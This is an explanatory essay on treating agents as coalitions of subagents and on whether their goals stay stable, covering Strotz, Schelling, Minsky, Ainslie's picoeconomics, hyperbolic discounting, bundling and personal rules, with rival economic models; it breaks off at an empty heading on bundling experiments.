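# Agents as coalitions of subagents, and whether their goals stay stable

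## What it means to call one agent a coalition

Most theories of choice treat a person, a firm or a machine as one agent, which has goals and picks the options that serve them. A smaller group of theories treats each of these as a coalition, a set of subagents whose differing goals together produce the behaviour of the whole. A subagent, or member, is a part to which an observer can sensibly ascribe goals of its own, and sometimes beliefs. A common human example is the smoker who destroys his cigarettes in disgust and three hours later is looking for a shop to buy more. A company is an easier case because it clearly has departments, and they clearly have different goals.

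If an agent is a coalition, its goals may not stay stable. One member may gain influence over another, and this may change the agent's behaviour even though no member's goals or beliefs have changed.

### A short history

The idea that one agent can be a coalition is old. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compared the soul to a chariot with one well-behaved horse and one unruly one. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012) traces today's two-part models of self-control back to that chariot. In his own theory, picoeconomics, a person's present and future selves bargain with each other. Plato and, much later, Bishop Butler also compared a person's inner conflicts to quarrels among citizens of a state.

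Strotz (1955) gave an economic version in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years and may revise the plan later. Strotz showed that if the weight on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, the person will generally abandon the plan, even when their means and desires turn out exactly as foreseen. The person will keep to the plan only if λ(t), the weight on a pleasure t years away, equals kᵗ for some constant k, so that each extra year of waiting reduces the weight by the same proportion. With k = 0.9, the weights on pleasures in 1957 and 1958 are in the ratio 10 to 9, whether the person is deciding in 1956 or in 1957. Under any other discount function, the ratio changes as the dates approach, and the person ends up in what Strotz called an "intertemporal tussle".

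The philosopher Jon Elster later used Ulysses, who was bound to the mast before the Sirens came within earshot, as the model of such a person. The economist Thomas Schelling gives a more ordinary example in *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980). As a boy, he resolved to toughen himself for Antarctica by sleeping with one blanket too few. The warm boy made that decision at bedtime, and the cold boy who woke in the night cursed him and swore to put the blanket back the next night, but at the next bedtime the warm boy decided again.

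In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed building a mind out of parts that are "each mindless by itself". In the section *Conflict*, a child's mind contains a Builder that stacks blocks and a Wrecker that knocks them down, and the two disagree about when the tower is tall enough. Minsky called the parts of a mind agents, though most are far simpler than a subagent in the sense used here.

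### Preferences, utility and gaps

To describe a disagreement among members, we need some vocabulary from decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry sets out in full. The basic notion is a preference relation, which compares options two at a time. A ≽ B means that the agent holds A to be at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. A preference relation is complete if A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) for every pair of options, and transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

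The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less.

Completeness is easier to doubt. Suppose Mira has two job offers, one from a school and one from an orchestra, and after much thought she ranks neither above the other. The school then adds £100 a year. She prefers the new school offer to the old one, so if she had been indifferent between the school and the orchestra, she should now prefer the school. But she is as torn as before. This is a preferential gap, meaning that her preferences leave the two offers unranked. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain after a small improvement to one option. The textbook chapter *Rationality* says that this kind of incompleteness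 makes choice impossible, which seems too strong. Mira has to answer both letters by Friday, and she will, even though her preferences don't determine how.

Perhaps Mira has a complete scale of value, with no gap, but notices only differences of more than 10 points. If the school is worth 50 points to her, the orchestra 58 and the improved school 61, she would notice that the improved school beats the original by 11 points, but she would notice no difference between the orchestra and either version of the school. This would explain everything she did, so one failed sweetener is weak evidence of a gap. Larger improvements would make a better test, though it may be hard to tell from choices alone whether someone has a wide gap or just fails to notice large differences.

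A utility function assigns each option a number, higher for preferred options and equal for options between which the agent is indifferent. Only complete and transitive preferences can be represented this way, so if Mira's gap is real, no single utility function represents her. When outcomes are uncertain, theorists use expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. These averages make sense only if differences between utilities are meaningful, as differences in degrees Celsius are. Theorists infer those differences from choices among lotteries, but the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary. The arbitrary unit matters because many theories of coalitions multiply each member's utilities by a weight and add up the results. Doubling all of one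 member's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight, so two members have "equal weight" only relative to a choice of units, and that choice needs justification.

### Members, rule and influence

A model of a coalition has to specify who the members are, what rule turns their goals into one choice, and how much influence each member has.

A coalition's members may exist side by side, like the departments of a company. If they decide by an explicit rule, such as majority or unanimity, the coalition is a committee. Members may also follow one another in time, like Schelling's warm boy and cold boy. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) does not count ordinary changes of mood as conflict between successive selves. A person who wants music in the morning and company at night has, in effect, a referee who treats the passing moods even-handedly. Conflict arises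 when there is no referee and each self, while in command, has strong views about what its successor should do.

The rule matters because a coalition can lack a complete and transitive ranking even when every member has one. Three members might rank three options in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In pairwise majority votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the committee's preferences are circular, like the stamp collector's. The problem isn't limited to majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also guarantee a complete and transitive ranking for the whole. A coalition's aggregate preference is the ranking its choices reveal when an observer views it as one agent. It may be incomplete even when every member ranks every option,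 as happens in committees whose members hold vetoes.

Bargaining power is any ability of a member to move the joint decision towards its own goals. It can take the form of a weight in a sum, but it can also come from other sources. The warm boy's power came entirely from timing. He was no stronger or wiser than the cold boy, but he got his way every night because the question of blankets came up at bedtime.

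### Three ways a coalition's choices can change

Ana and Ben take one holiday together each summer. Ana prefers the mountains and Ben prefers the coast. Their rule is to return to last year's place unless both want a change. In their first summer they go to the coast because of a cheap flight, so they go to the coast every year after that. Another couple with the same tastes and the same rule happen to start in the Alps, and they return there every year. This is history dependence, in which different pasts lead to different outcomes even though the members, their influence and the rule are the same. Neither couple has changed its goals. Each couple's aggregate preference doesn't rank the coast against the mountains, so the place they happened to visit first determines where they go later.

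Suppose Ana and Ben had agreed on a different rule from the start. Before each trip they both guess what it will cost, and whoever comes closer decides where they go the next year. A coin toss gives Ana the first choice, and she picks the Alps. Ben's guess is closer, so he picks the coast for the following summer. In one sense the household's taste has changed, since it chose the Alps over the coast one year and the coast over the Alps the next, and an outsider who saw only the trips would conclude that it had. But Ana and Ben are still carrying out the conditional plan they both accepted at the start. An agreed shift is a change in the members' influence that follows a rule they accepted at the start, as it does here.

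Suppose instead that Ben's salary doubles and he tells Ana that he will go to the coast alone unless she gives up her say, and she gives in. Or suppose Ana's mother moves in and her preferences start to influence the couple's choices, though nobody decided that they should. These are cases of unagreed drift, in which the aggregate preference changes through renegotiation, breach or new membership that the original agreement did not provide for. Whether a change counts as unagreed drift does not depend on its size or fairness. If the couple had agreed in advance that the higher earner would choose, Ben's pay rise would have led to the same holiday by an agreed shift.

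The question of whether an agent's goals are stable has to be made more exact before anyone can answer it. An agent's choices may vary while its ranking of the options stays fixed, and the ranking may vary while the agent keeps to its original plan. Shefrin (2025) observes in a survey chapter that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time. That description alone does not separate Ben's better guess from his ultimatum. Strotz's test is whether the later agent would confirm the earlier plan, and it applies well here. In his example, a man may give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday. He can foresee this and plan for it, and when the day comes he will agree with the plan. If he gives the date extra weight merely because it is now close, he will not agree with his earlier plan.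 Schelling's hotel guests differ in the same way. Both expect to want the late film, but one asks for a room with a television and the other would pay extra to have the set disconnected.

The word "agreed" fits successive selves less well than it fits two people. Ana and Ben can accept a rule together, but tomorrow's self is not there today to accept anything. A theory that describes agreements between successive selves needs to explain what takes the place of this mutual acceptance.

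Minsky's parts cannot agree to anything either, but their influence still changes. According to the *Glossary of Terms* from his book, his principle of non-compromise is that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its competitors, until others take control. If Builder and Wrecker fight for too long, the child stops playing and does something else.

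### Real members and as-if members

The claim that a mind contains subagents is much stronger than the claim that its choices look as if it did. Schelling held that people act as if two selves took turns in command, but he declined to say whether there really are two.

The evidence for an as-if claim is a record of choices. The coalition model has to fit those choices, and to be useful it should also predict new ones better than a single-agent model of similar complexity. Prediction is the harder test, because it is easy to invent members that fit past choices. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences on the spot, influenced by how a question is worded, and that the separate considerations supposedly behind a choice are often rationalisations of it. If they are right, an observer who infers a "thrifty self" from one set of purchases should not expect to find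 it in the next.

If an as-if committee model fits Mira's choices, whatever it implies about those choices alone is true of her, but its implications about her inner workings may not be. A committee with vetoes would show the same gap as Mira, but so would a single mind that lacked information about the two jobs or had stopped thinking about them. So a good fit doesn't establish that she has a music-loving part that somebody could persuade separately or weaken.

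To support the literal claim, an investigator must identify the parts by some means other than the choices they are supposed to explain, and preferably change one part and observe how the whole responds. This is easy with a company, where one can interview the safety department or close it. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit uses a test that falls somewhere between the two claims. The test is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict what it does. Kulveit is interested in systems where both the whole and its parts pass. Most of Minsky's parts would presumably fail, though even he wrote of Builder "wanting" a taller tower.

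Qualifying as an agent at one level doesn't ensure qualifying at the other. A reader's comment on Kulveit's piece gives an example. Two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each player's choice makes sense if they believe the other would anticipate and exploit a fixed choice. Together, the two tosses produce an even lottery over four outcomes. The pair doesn't qualify as a third agent, because no goal could make that lottery its uniquely best option. An average of four values never exceeds the highest of them, and the pair could have had the best outcome for certain.

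The question of whether a person is literally a coalition may have more than one answer. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, distinguishes the personas that emerge from a person's mental processes from their substrate, and argues that several personas can be in conflict while the substrate remains one. The most direct evidence for separate parts comes from brain imaging. McClure and colleagues reported in 2004 and 2007 that valuation areas which humans share with other animals respond only to imminent rewards, while areas of the prefrontal cortex respond to rewards at any delay. This is suggestive, but a brain region can respond to one kind of reward without having goals of its own. Ainslie doubts that brain centres have incompatible goals. In his theory, the conflict is between a person's successive states of motivation, and it doesn't require any conflict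 between brain regions.

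## Bargaining between present and future selves

A person's future self cannot agree to anything in the present. According to picoeconomics, Ainslie's theory of the divided person, she can still keep to a plan because each choice affects what she can expect of herself later. Ainslie set out the theory in a long and difficult book, *Picoeconomics* (1992), then more simply in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), and again in *Willpower with and without effort* (2021). The name is short for "micro-micro-economics", because he analyses the motives within one person as economists analyse the parties in a market. The theory depends on the shape of the curve relating a reward's value to the delay before it arrives.

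### Why preferences reverse

Suppose a reward would be worth A to someone if it came at once, but it will come only after t days. The conventional formula for its present value is

V = A·dᵗ

where d is the fraction of the value that survives each extra day of waiting. This is the exponential curve that banks use, and d is the constant that Strotz called k. Ainslie holds that people and other animals discount along a hyperbola instead, unless they have learned to do otherwise:

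V = A/(1 + kt)

In this formula, which comes from the psychologist James Mazur, k measures impatience.

Rosa's k is 0.5 per day, which is very high for money but keeps the arithmetic short. She can have £50 now or £100 in three days. The £100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.5 × 3) = £40 to her now, so she takes the £50. The values change if she considers the same two rewards further in advance.

| Days until the £50 | Value of the £50 | Value of the £100, which comes three days after it |
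|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

When the £50 is more than one day away, Rosa prefers to wait for the £100. With exactly a day to go she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the £50.

This happens because each day of delay adds the same amount to both denominators. When the £50 is immediate, the denominators are 1 and 2.5, a large enough difference to outweigh the £100 being twice as much. When the £50 is ten days away, they are 6 and 7.5, and the difference is too small to do so. As the delay grows, the ratio of the two values approaches 2 to 1, the ratio of the amounts.

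With exponential discounting, each day of distance multiplies both values by d, so the ratio of the £100's value to the £50's stays at 2d³. If d is about 0.737, the £100 is again worth 40 when the £50 is immediate, but the £50 is preferred by 5 to 4 at every distance. A sufficiently patient exponential discounter would always prefer the £100.

Animals and people both show reversals like Rosa's. Picoeconomics, Ainslie's website on the theory, describes a 1981 experiment in which pigeons chose between a small amount of food and a larger amount four seconds later. They took the small amount when it was immediate, but shifted to the larger one as the experimenters lengthened the delay before the small one to 12 seconds. Scott-Kakures's review of *Breakdown of Will* recounts a similar choice that Ainslie often asks audiences to imagine, between a $100 cheque they can cash now and a $200 cheque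 they can't cash for three years. More than half usually say they would take the $100, but virtually everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. Because the cheques are imaginary, these answers are weaker evidence than the pigeons' choices. But fear that the payer might go bankrupt would not explain the reversal if the risk were the same every year, because a constant risk reduces value exponentially, which doesn't reverse preferences.

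A rush of appetite at the sight of an immediate reward, which some two-system models rely on, can't be the whole explanation either. Ainslie cites subjects who, with no immediate reward on offer, preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three, but often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six.

A preference reversal shows that a person's discount curve is not exponential, but not that it is a hyperbola. Hyperbolas have generally fitted the data better than exponentials. The shape of the curve doesn't show what produces it, because an average of several exponential curves with different discount rates bends in much the same way. The main exception to hyperbolic discounting that Ainslie and his collaborators recognise is financial planning, where people often do discount exponentially, as bankers do. Ainslie thinks people learn to do this.

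Rosa makes no mistake about the amounts or the dates. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso point out that someone like her may maximise her discounted reward at every moment and still make choices she would reject on a longer view. She fails Strotz's test because her later self doesn't confirm the earlier plan. But her preferences among distant rewards stay stable while those rewards remain distant, which is why Ainslie and Monterosso speak of a person's single "longest-range interest".

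### Interests and limited warfare

Ainslie defines an interest as the set of mental processes that a person has learned because they lead to a particular reward. A drinker's interest in drinking might include remembering which bars open early and coming up with reasons to celebrate. Her interest in sobriety might include walking home by a street that avoids the bars. Processes that bring reward persist and the rest tend to disappear, so a person's interests compete with each other without anyone planning it.

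An interest based on a distant reward will lose to a rival interest when a smaller reward comes close, so it will survive only if it includes some way of forestalling its rivals. This need not take much intelligence. Some pigeons that always took small, immediate food also learned to peck, beforehand, a key whose only effect was to make that food unavailable. They presumably had no insight into their own impatience. At the time of the peck, the larger, later reward had the higher discounted value.

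A person may have many interests, and none of them is always the far-sighted one. Someone who wants good relations with her colleagues may have to restrain a wish for revenge on one of them. But revenge takes planning, so to get it she may have to restrain an urge to shout at him in the corridor. For this reason Ainslie rejects models that divide the person into one planner and one impulsive doer, each with its own abilities.

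Ainslie sometimes describes the bargaining parties as interests and sometimes as successive selves. The two descriptions are compatible if a self is the person at one moment, who chooses whatever then offers the greatest reward after discounting for delay. An interest persists across many such selves, and its influence on their choices rises and falls as its reward approaches and recedes.

The selves are in what Ainslie calls limited warfare, because they share some goals but not others. On Saturday night the drinker wants to get drunk, but both she and her Sunday self want to be healthy and employed next year. According to Picoeconomics, an interest in getting drunk will fail if it brings the prospect of becoming an alcoholic, and an interest in sobriety will fail if it rules out too much present comfort. Each side therefore has something to gain from a truce.

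A person can avoid having to bargain with her future selves by binding herself in advance, as Ulysses did, or by refusing to think about the temptation. Ainslie is more interested in how someone could refuse a drink in front of her while thinking clearly about how much she would enjoy it.

### Bundling

Suppose Rosa will face her choice three times, five days apart, and has to decide now for all three. She can take £50 today, on day 5 and on day 10, or £100 on days 3, 8 and 13. Adding up the values in the table gives

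- smaller rewards: 50 + 14.3 + 8.3 = 72.6
- larger rewards: 40 + 20 + 13.3 = 73.3

So she now chooses to wait, though she would have taken the £50 if today's choice had stood alone. The £50 is imminent in only one of the three pairs. She already prefers the £100 in the other two, and together those preferences outweigh her preference for the £50 in the first. The margin is narrow. With only two choices, the smaller rewards would still be worth more to her, by 64.3 to 60, but with ten the larger rewards would be worth more, by 117.2 to 97.1.

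Bundling identical choices does not change an exponential discounter's preference. The three smaller rewards are worth 50 × (1 + d⁵ + d¹⁰) to her, and the three larger ones are worth 100d³ × (1 + d⁵ + d¹⁰). The bracket is the same in both, so it cannot affect which is greater. With d at about 0.737, the totals are 63.2 and 50.6, the same ratio of 5 to 4 as for a single choice. The ratio would stay the same if more choices were added.

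Bundling works with hyperbolic discounting because the curve flattens at long delays, so distant rewards keep enough value to matter when added together. Ainslie compares an exponential and a hyperbolic curve that both give a reward of 10 a value of 1 when it is ten days away. If nine more such rewards follow at ten-day intervals, all ten together are worth 1.11 on the exponential curve and 3.08 on the hyperbolic one. In experiments, students and rats have chosen more patiently when they had to make a series of choices at once.

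Aristotle and Kant both connected self-control with choosing by principle instead of case by case, but this advice doesn't explain what motivates people to follow a principle. In Ainslie's theory, the motivation comes from the distant rewards themselves, so he doesn't need to add a separate faculty of will.

### Just this once

In ordinary life, Rosa doesn't have to decide for all three occasions at once. She can take today's £50 and resolve to wait on the other two. She values that plan at 50 + 20 + 13.3 = 83.3, more than either bundle. Five days later, she will again prefer to take the immediate money and wait on later occasions.

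She might resist if she thinks she will probably do next time what she does now. If she gives in today, she has less reason to believe that she will wait on day 5, so the 83.3 may not be available. She predicts her later choices partly from her present one, and those predictions affect what she chooses now by changing how much the present choice seems to be worth. Ainslie calls this process recursive self-prediction.

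The situation now resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here, cooperating means waiting for the £100, and Rosa's later selves count as one player. Today's self values defecting while the later selves cooperate at 83.3, mutual cooperation at 73.3, mutual defection at 72.6, and being the only one who waits at 62.6. When two people play such a game repeatedly, they may cooperate because each expects the other to stop cooperating if he defects. Ainslie claims that a person's successive selves can reach a similar arrangement.

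Today's self gives up 10 by refusing the £50, but becomes more confident that the two later selves will also wait. Their waiting is worth 10.7 from today's point of view. Suppose the person thinks the later selves will either both wait or both give in. Then refusing is worthwhile only if it raises her probability that they will wait by more than 93 percentage points. If she expects nine further choices instead of two, waiting in all nine is worth 30.1, and a rise of 34 points is enough. So a self-enforcing rule is much easier to sustain when the temptation will recur many times, and when the person takes each choice as strong evidence about the rest.

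It also helps if no self knows that its choice is the last. A self that knew this would have no later choices to protect, so it would take the £50. The self before it could foresee this and would take the £50 too, and by the same reasoning so would every earlier self, back to today's. A dieter rarely knows which dessert will be her last, so this may not be much of a problem in practice.

A personal rule states which choices count as cooperation. Ainslie compares it to the tacit understanding among nations not to use nuclear weapons. The rule holds without outside enforcement as long as the gain from breaking it on any one occasion is smaller than the loss of confidence that would follow.

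Ainslie and Monterosso offer a thought experiment as evidence that people treat present choices as precedents. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, smoking it seems harmless. Abstaining is worth the effort only if her future smoking is in doubt, so Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that today's cigarette matters as a precedent.

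This conclusion goes further than the story supports. A cigarette today may also strengthen tomorrow's craving chemically, and the angel's announcement makes that effect irrelevant too. The story shows that today's choice matters because of its connection with later ones, but that connection might be chemical. Choices about money avoid this problem because receiving £50 doesn't create a chemical craving. Kirby and Guastello found in 2001 that students became somewhat more patient about money when just told that their present choice was the best indication of their later ones.

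### Can a later self repay an earlier one?

In a repeated game between two people, a player who has been cheated can cheat back. But a later self can't punish or reward an earlier one, because the earlier self is gone by the time the later self chooses. Today's self therefore seems able to defect without being punished.

Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, concedes that a later self "can never literally retaliate" and that the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore cannot arise within one person. He argues, however, that loss of confidence has the same effect as retaliation. If a dieter breaks her diet today, tomorrow's self will expect less from the diet and so have less reason to keep to it. When tomorrow's self gives in too, the long-range hopes of today's self suffer. Today's self can foresee this and is deterred from breaking the diet.

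He illustrated the reply with a game at a conference. He would go along the rows of the audience and ask each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". A defector would get one euro. A cooperator would get ten cents, and so would everyone else in the room. The game would stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns, and he asked everyone to care only about their own winnings. Nobody played twice, so nobody could gain by punishing an earlier player. But a player might still have had a reason to cooperate, because later players would look at the record when guessing what the rest would do. Cooperating cost her 90 cents, so she gained if it led to more than nine later cooperations that would not otherwise have happened.

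The game resolves the part of the objection that concerns punishment. It also shows how demanding the alternative is, since a player has to believe that one word from her will sway ten strangers. A person probably has better reason to believe that her own next choice will resemble her last one. Ainslie and his colleagues tried the game for real money with a roomful of recovering addicts, but social pressure affected the players more than the announced rewards did, so the trial provides little evidence about either case.

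When Rosa turns down the £50, today's self immediately gets a better prospect in return. If her later selves let her down, the self that made the sacrifice will not be around to find out. So the bargain requires her to trust her later selves when she makes each choice, whether or not that trust turns out to be justified. This makes it easier to strike than a bargain between two people, but also easier to sustain by self-deception.

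In *Shaping your past selves*, Peijnenburg proposes that an action can shape past behaviour as well as serve as a precedent for future behaviour. One might say, for example, that someone who stays sober for years makes her first miserable evening without a drink the start of her recovery rather than just a miserable evening. The later self might then be giving the earlier one something in return. But this could motivate the earlier self only if she expected it, so it still depends on self-prediction.

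The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a different worry about *Picoeconomics*, and Scott-Kakures thinks it is still pressing. When a man is deciding whether to drink tonight, his abstaining last night is evidence about what he will do, but it isn't obviously a reason to abstain. If he consults his record to find out whether he will drink, he seems to be forecasting his decision instead of making it. Ainslie and Monterosso answer that forecasting is part of deciding. The man can estimate from his record how likely he is to stay sober in the future, and therefore how much he risks by drinking tonight.

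I think this answer succeeds only if tonight's choice carries information about later ones that the man doesn't already have.

If he knew exactly how impatient he is and how tempting every future drink will be, he would learn nothing from abstaining tonight. Most people don't know themselves that well. The economists Bénabou and Tirole, whose 2004 model follows Ainslie's in most respects, assume that people remember their past motives poorly and so have to infer them from what they did. Another possibility is that each self keeps the rule only if no earlier self has broken it, and expects the others to do the same. Tonight's choice then matters because later selves will base their own choices on it.

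*The will* (2005), a commentary on Ainslie's theory, accepts that the force of a commitment depends partly on what a present choice predicts about later ones, but doubts that there are competing parties who bargain, whether these are interests or momentary selves. The criticism has some force, because a single agent who discounts hyperbolically and learns about herself from her own behaviour would make the same choices as Ainslie's population of bargainers. Describing those choices as bargaining makes it easier to see why the selves' goals conflict and why a truce would help, but this supports the claim that the agent behaves as if she had members more than the claim that she literally has them.

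### Several equilibria

Suppose two women have the same discount curve and face the same temptations. One has been sober for a year and expects to remain so. She has a lot to lose by drinking tonight, so she doesn't drink. The other has broken every resolution and expects to break the next one too. She has little to lose by drinking tonight, so she drinks. Each woman is in equilibrium, meaning that her choices make sense given her expectations and confirm them.

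This is history dependence, since the women differ only in their pasts. It is less stable than the kind that kept Ana and Ben going back to the coast, because the past affects each woman's choices only through what she believes about herself. If she interprets her record differently, she can move from one equilibrium to the other, even if her discount curve and the available rewards stay the same. Ainslie accepts that his theory therefore cannot predict a unique choice from a person's prior incentives, and he suspects that this is why economists have avoided the theory.

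It also makes the theory hard to test. Whether a smoker abstains or smokes, the theory can attribute the outcome to her expectations having held or failed, and nobody else can observe those expectations directly. *Problems with internalization* (2005), another commentary, similarly argues that the theory becomes less testable the more it applies concepts that get their meaning from overt behaviour to processes inside the person. Experimenters can partly get around this by manipulating expectations, as Kirby and Guastello did, but a plausible story about someone's relapse is still weak evidence for the theory.

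A single lapse can undo a rule. It lowers the person's confidence that she will keep the rule, which leaves less at stake in the next choice and makes another lapse more likely. Trust seems easier to lose than to regain. Picoeconomics describes a 2002 experiment by Monterosso and colleagues in which each subject repeatedly chose between 100 points for herself (defecting) and 70 points each for herself and a partner (cooperating). Once her choices had settled, the experimenters falsely reported that the partner had switched. A false report of defection changed her later choices much more than a false report of cooperation. The subjects believed they were dealing with another person, so the result is only an analogy for trust in oneself, but nineteenth-century writers on the will had noticed the same asymmetry.

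A plausible exception is also dangerous because the person can make it without feeling that she has broken her rule. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve is no evidence of how she will behave during the rest of the year. She may be right, but the same reasoning may apply to her birthday, and to Saturdays. According to Ainslie, rationalisation serves to let the present self have its reward without lowering the expected value of the rule, at least until the exceptions become too frequent to ignore.

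Rules therefore last longer when they have a bright line, a boundary that stands out from the others the person might have chosen. "No cigarettes" has a bright line, unlike "moderate meals". Ainslie cites figures suggesting that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only about 5 percent of overweight dieters achieve a lasting loss. The contrast fits his theory, but it could have other causes, such as the body's resistance to losing weight.

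Using an exception that the rule already contained is an agreed shift, in the sense used for Ana and Ben. If a woman's rule has always allowed champagne at weddings, her interest in drinking can prevail at a wedding without breaking the rule. If she first thinks of the exception while holding the glass, that is unagreed drift. The two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice, because the rule is unwritten and only the woman, who wants the drink, can say what it meant.

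### Rules that become compulsive

Besides giving way too easily, rules can become too strong, according to Ainslie, who saw such cases as a psychiatrist. *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* describes willpower as "potentially strong but somewhat rigid", and both qualities come from treating choices as precedents. Once a choice matters mainly as a precedent, the person pays less attention to what she would get from it. If a dieter can't tell whether she will later see eating a sandwich as a lapse, the safe course is to leave it, and then to leave anything that resembles it. She may end up treating even a failure to be this cautious as a lapse.

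Rules also favour whatever is easy to count. A person can check whether she has saved £200 this month much more easily than whether she has been generous or rested enough. So a rule about money may win out over subtler aims that would have satisfied her more. Ainslie and Monterosso give the miser as the extreme case. A strict diet may likewise win out over a rule to stop eating when no longer hungry, because hunger is open to interpretation.

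After a lapse, a person may preserve her general confidence by deciding that some situation is beyond her control: she can't speak in public, or she can't stop once she has opened the doughnuts. Ainslie calls such areas lapse districts. They protect the rule everywhere else, but inside them she expects to fail and has nothing at stake, so her failures become as stable as her successes. She may also learn not to notice lapses. This can serve both her short-range and her long-range interests, since noticing would interrupt the pleasure and damage the expectation on which the rule depends. Ainslie and Monterosso give the examples of money that disappears despite a strict budget and people who "eat like a bird" and mysteriously gain weight.

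A person can stay bound by an agreement among her present and future selves long after it has stopped serving her longest-range interest. Her selves could presumably agree on a better rule, but a proposal to relax the old one looks exactly like a rationalisation. A miser who thinks of spending more freely can't easily tell whether he has had an insight or is about to lapse, and if he treats the change as a lapse, it will damage his confidence as a lapse would. He may therefore keep the rule because he is afraid of what would follow if he broke it.

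In such cases the long-range interest may do better if the rule sometimes fails. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that an alcoholic who is too rigid when sober may gain something from her binges, which give her experiences that her rules forbid and end before they do unlimited damage. Her long-range and short-range interests are then in effect allies against the rule. This is a clinical conjecture, and people could easily abuse it as an excuse for drinking. If it is right, the cycle of sobriety and drunkenness can itself be stable, and the binges alone would not show that the truce had collapsed.

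## Experiments on self-control and rival models of the divided person

Stories like that of the binge-drinking alcoholic fit several theories of divided motivation, so the claim that people bargain with their future selves needs experimental support. Most of the experiments give a person or an animal a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They show convincingly that preferences can reverse as the rewards approach. There is much less evidence that people restrain themselves by treating each choice as a precedent.

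### Reversals and precommitment

People reverse their preferences about as readily as pigeons do. Ainslie and Monterosso report that in a 1995 experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein, more than 90 percent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier cash award to a larger, later one as the delays to both grew.

Financial planning is a large exception to hyperbolic discounting. Ainslie acknowledges in his 2021 article on willpower that, for about half of the adults studied, an exponential curve fits their financial choices better than a hyperbolic one. Children do seem to discount hyperbolically, which fits his view that these adults learned to be patient. But this doesn't show how they learned it, and personal rules are only one possible explanation.

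If a subject's preferences at different times really conflict, it should sometimes restrict its own later choices. The simplest example is Ainslie's 1974 experiment, in which pigeons pecked a key to remove a tempting option. Deluty and colleagues found something similar with electric shocks in 1983. Their animals pressed a lever that committed them in advance to a smaller, sooner shock. Otherwise they would have had to choose when the smaller shock was immediate, and would have been tempted to choose a larger, later one.

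Straining people's self-control in a laboratory is hard, so the human evidence comes mainly from surveys and everyday behaviour. Some shoppers buy tempting goods in small packages although large ones are cheaper per unit, and some students choose early deadlines for their own term papers. The deadlines are better evidence, since shoppers may lack the money or cupboard space for large packages.

All of this is evidence that earlier and later preferences conflict, but every theory discussed below predicts that. A pigeon that removes the tempting option prevents its later self from choosing it, without any bargaining between the two.

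### Planners, doers and short-run selves

In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided the person into a farsighted planner and a shortsighted doer. The planner sets policies but depends on the doer to carry them out. The planner and doer have fixed characters, whereas any of Ainslie's interests may be the patient party in one conflict and the impatient party in another.

David Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic model, from the 1990s, divides the person only by time and changes the shape of the discount curve. An immediate reward keeps its full value, A. At any delay of t days its value is

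V = Aβδᵗ

where δ does the same job as d in the exponential formula, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is a single penalty for not being immediate. Suppose Rosa's β is 0.45 and her δ is 1, so that she cares only about whether a reward is immediate. The £100 in three days is worth £45 to her, and she takes the £50. Ten days in advance, the £50 is worth £22.50 and the £100 is still worth £45, so she prefers to wait.

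According to Ainslie, economists adopted this formula largely because it is easier to work with than a hyperbola and lets them predict a single choice from a person's incentives. It predicts a sudden reversal when the smaller reward becomes immediate, so it has trouble explaining why some people reverse their preferences between rewards that are all at least a year away. McClure and colleagues later replaced the sudden jump with a second, steeper exponential curve added to the first. Their formula fits more of the data, as expected given its extra parameter.

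In Laibson's formula, Rosa has no way to resist a temptation already in front of her. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished naive people, who don't foresee their reversals and so fail to complete their plans, from sophisticated people, who foresee their reversals and avoid tempting situations.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model (2006) does allow a person to resist temptation. A long-run self interacts with a succession of short-run selves and can change what they want, but this takes more effort the stronger the temptation is. When the immediate £50 is worth £10 more to Rosa than the delayed £100, the effort of refusing it is equivalent to losing some multiple of that £10. In a 2010 version of the model, resisting also uses up a stock of willpower, which then recovers. The model predicts that people will pay to avoid the effort of resisting. In Ainslie's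 theory, that effort depends less on the strength of the temptation than on how confident the person is of keeping her rule. If she is certain that she will keep it, refusing should be easy.

### Bundling experiments

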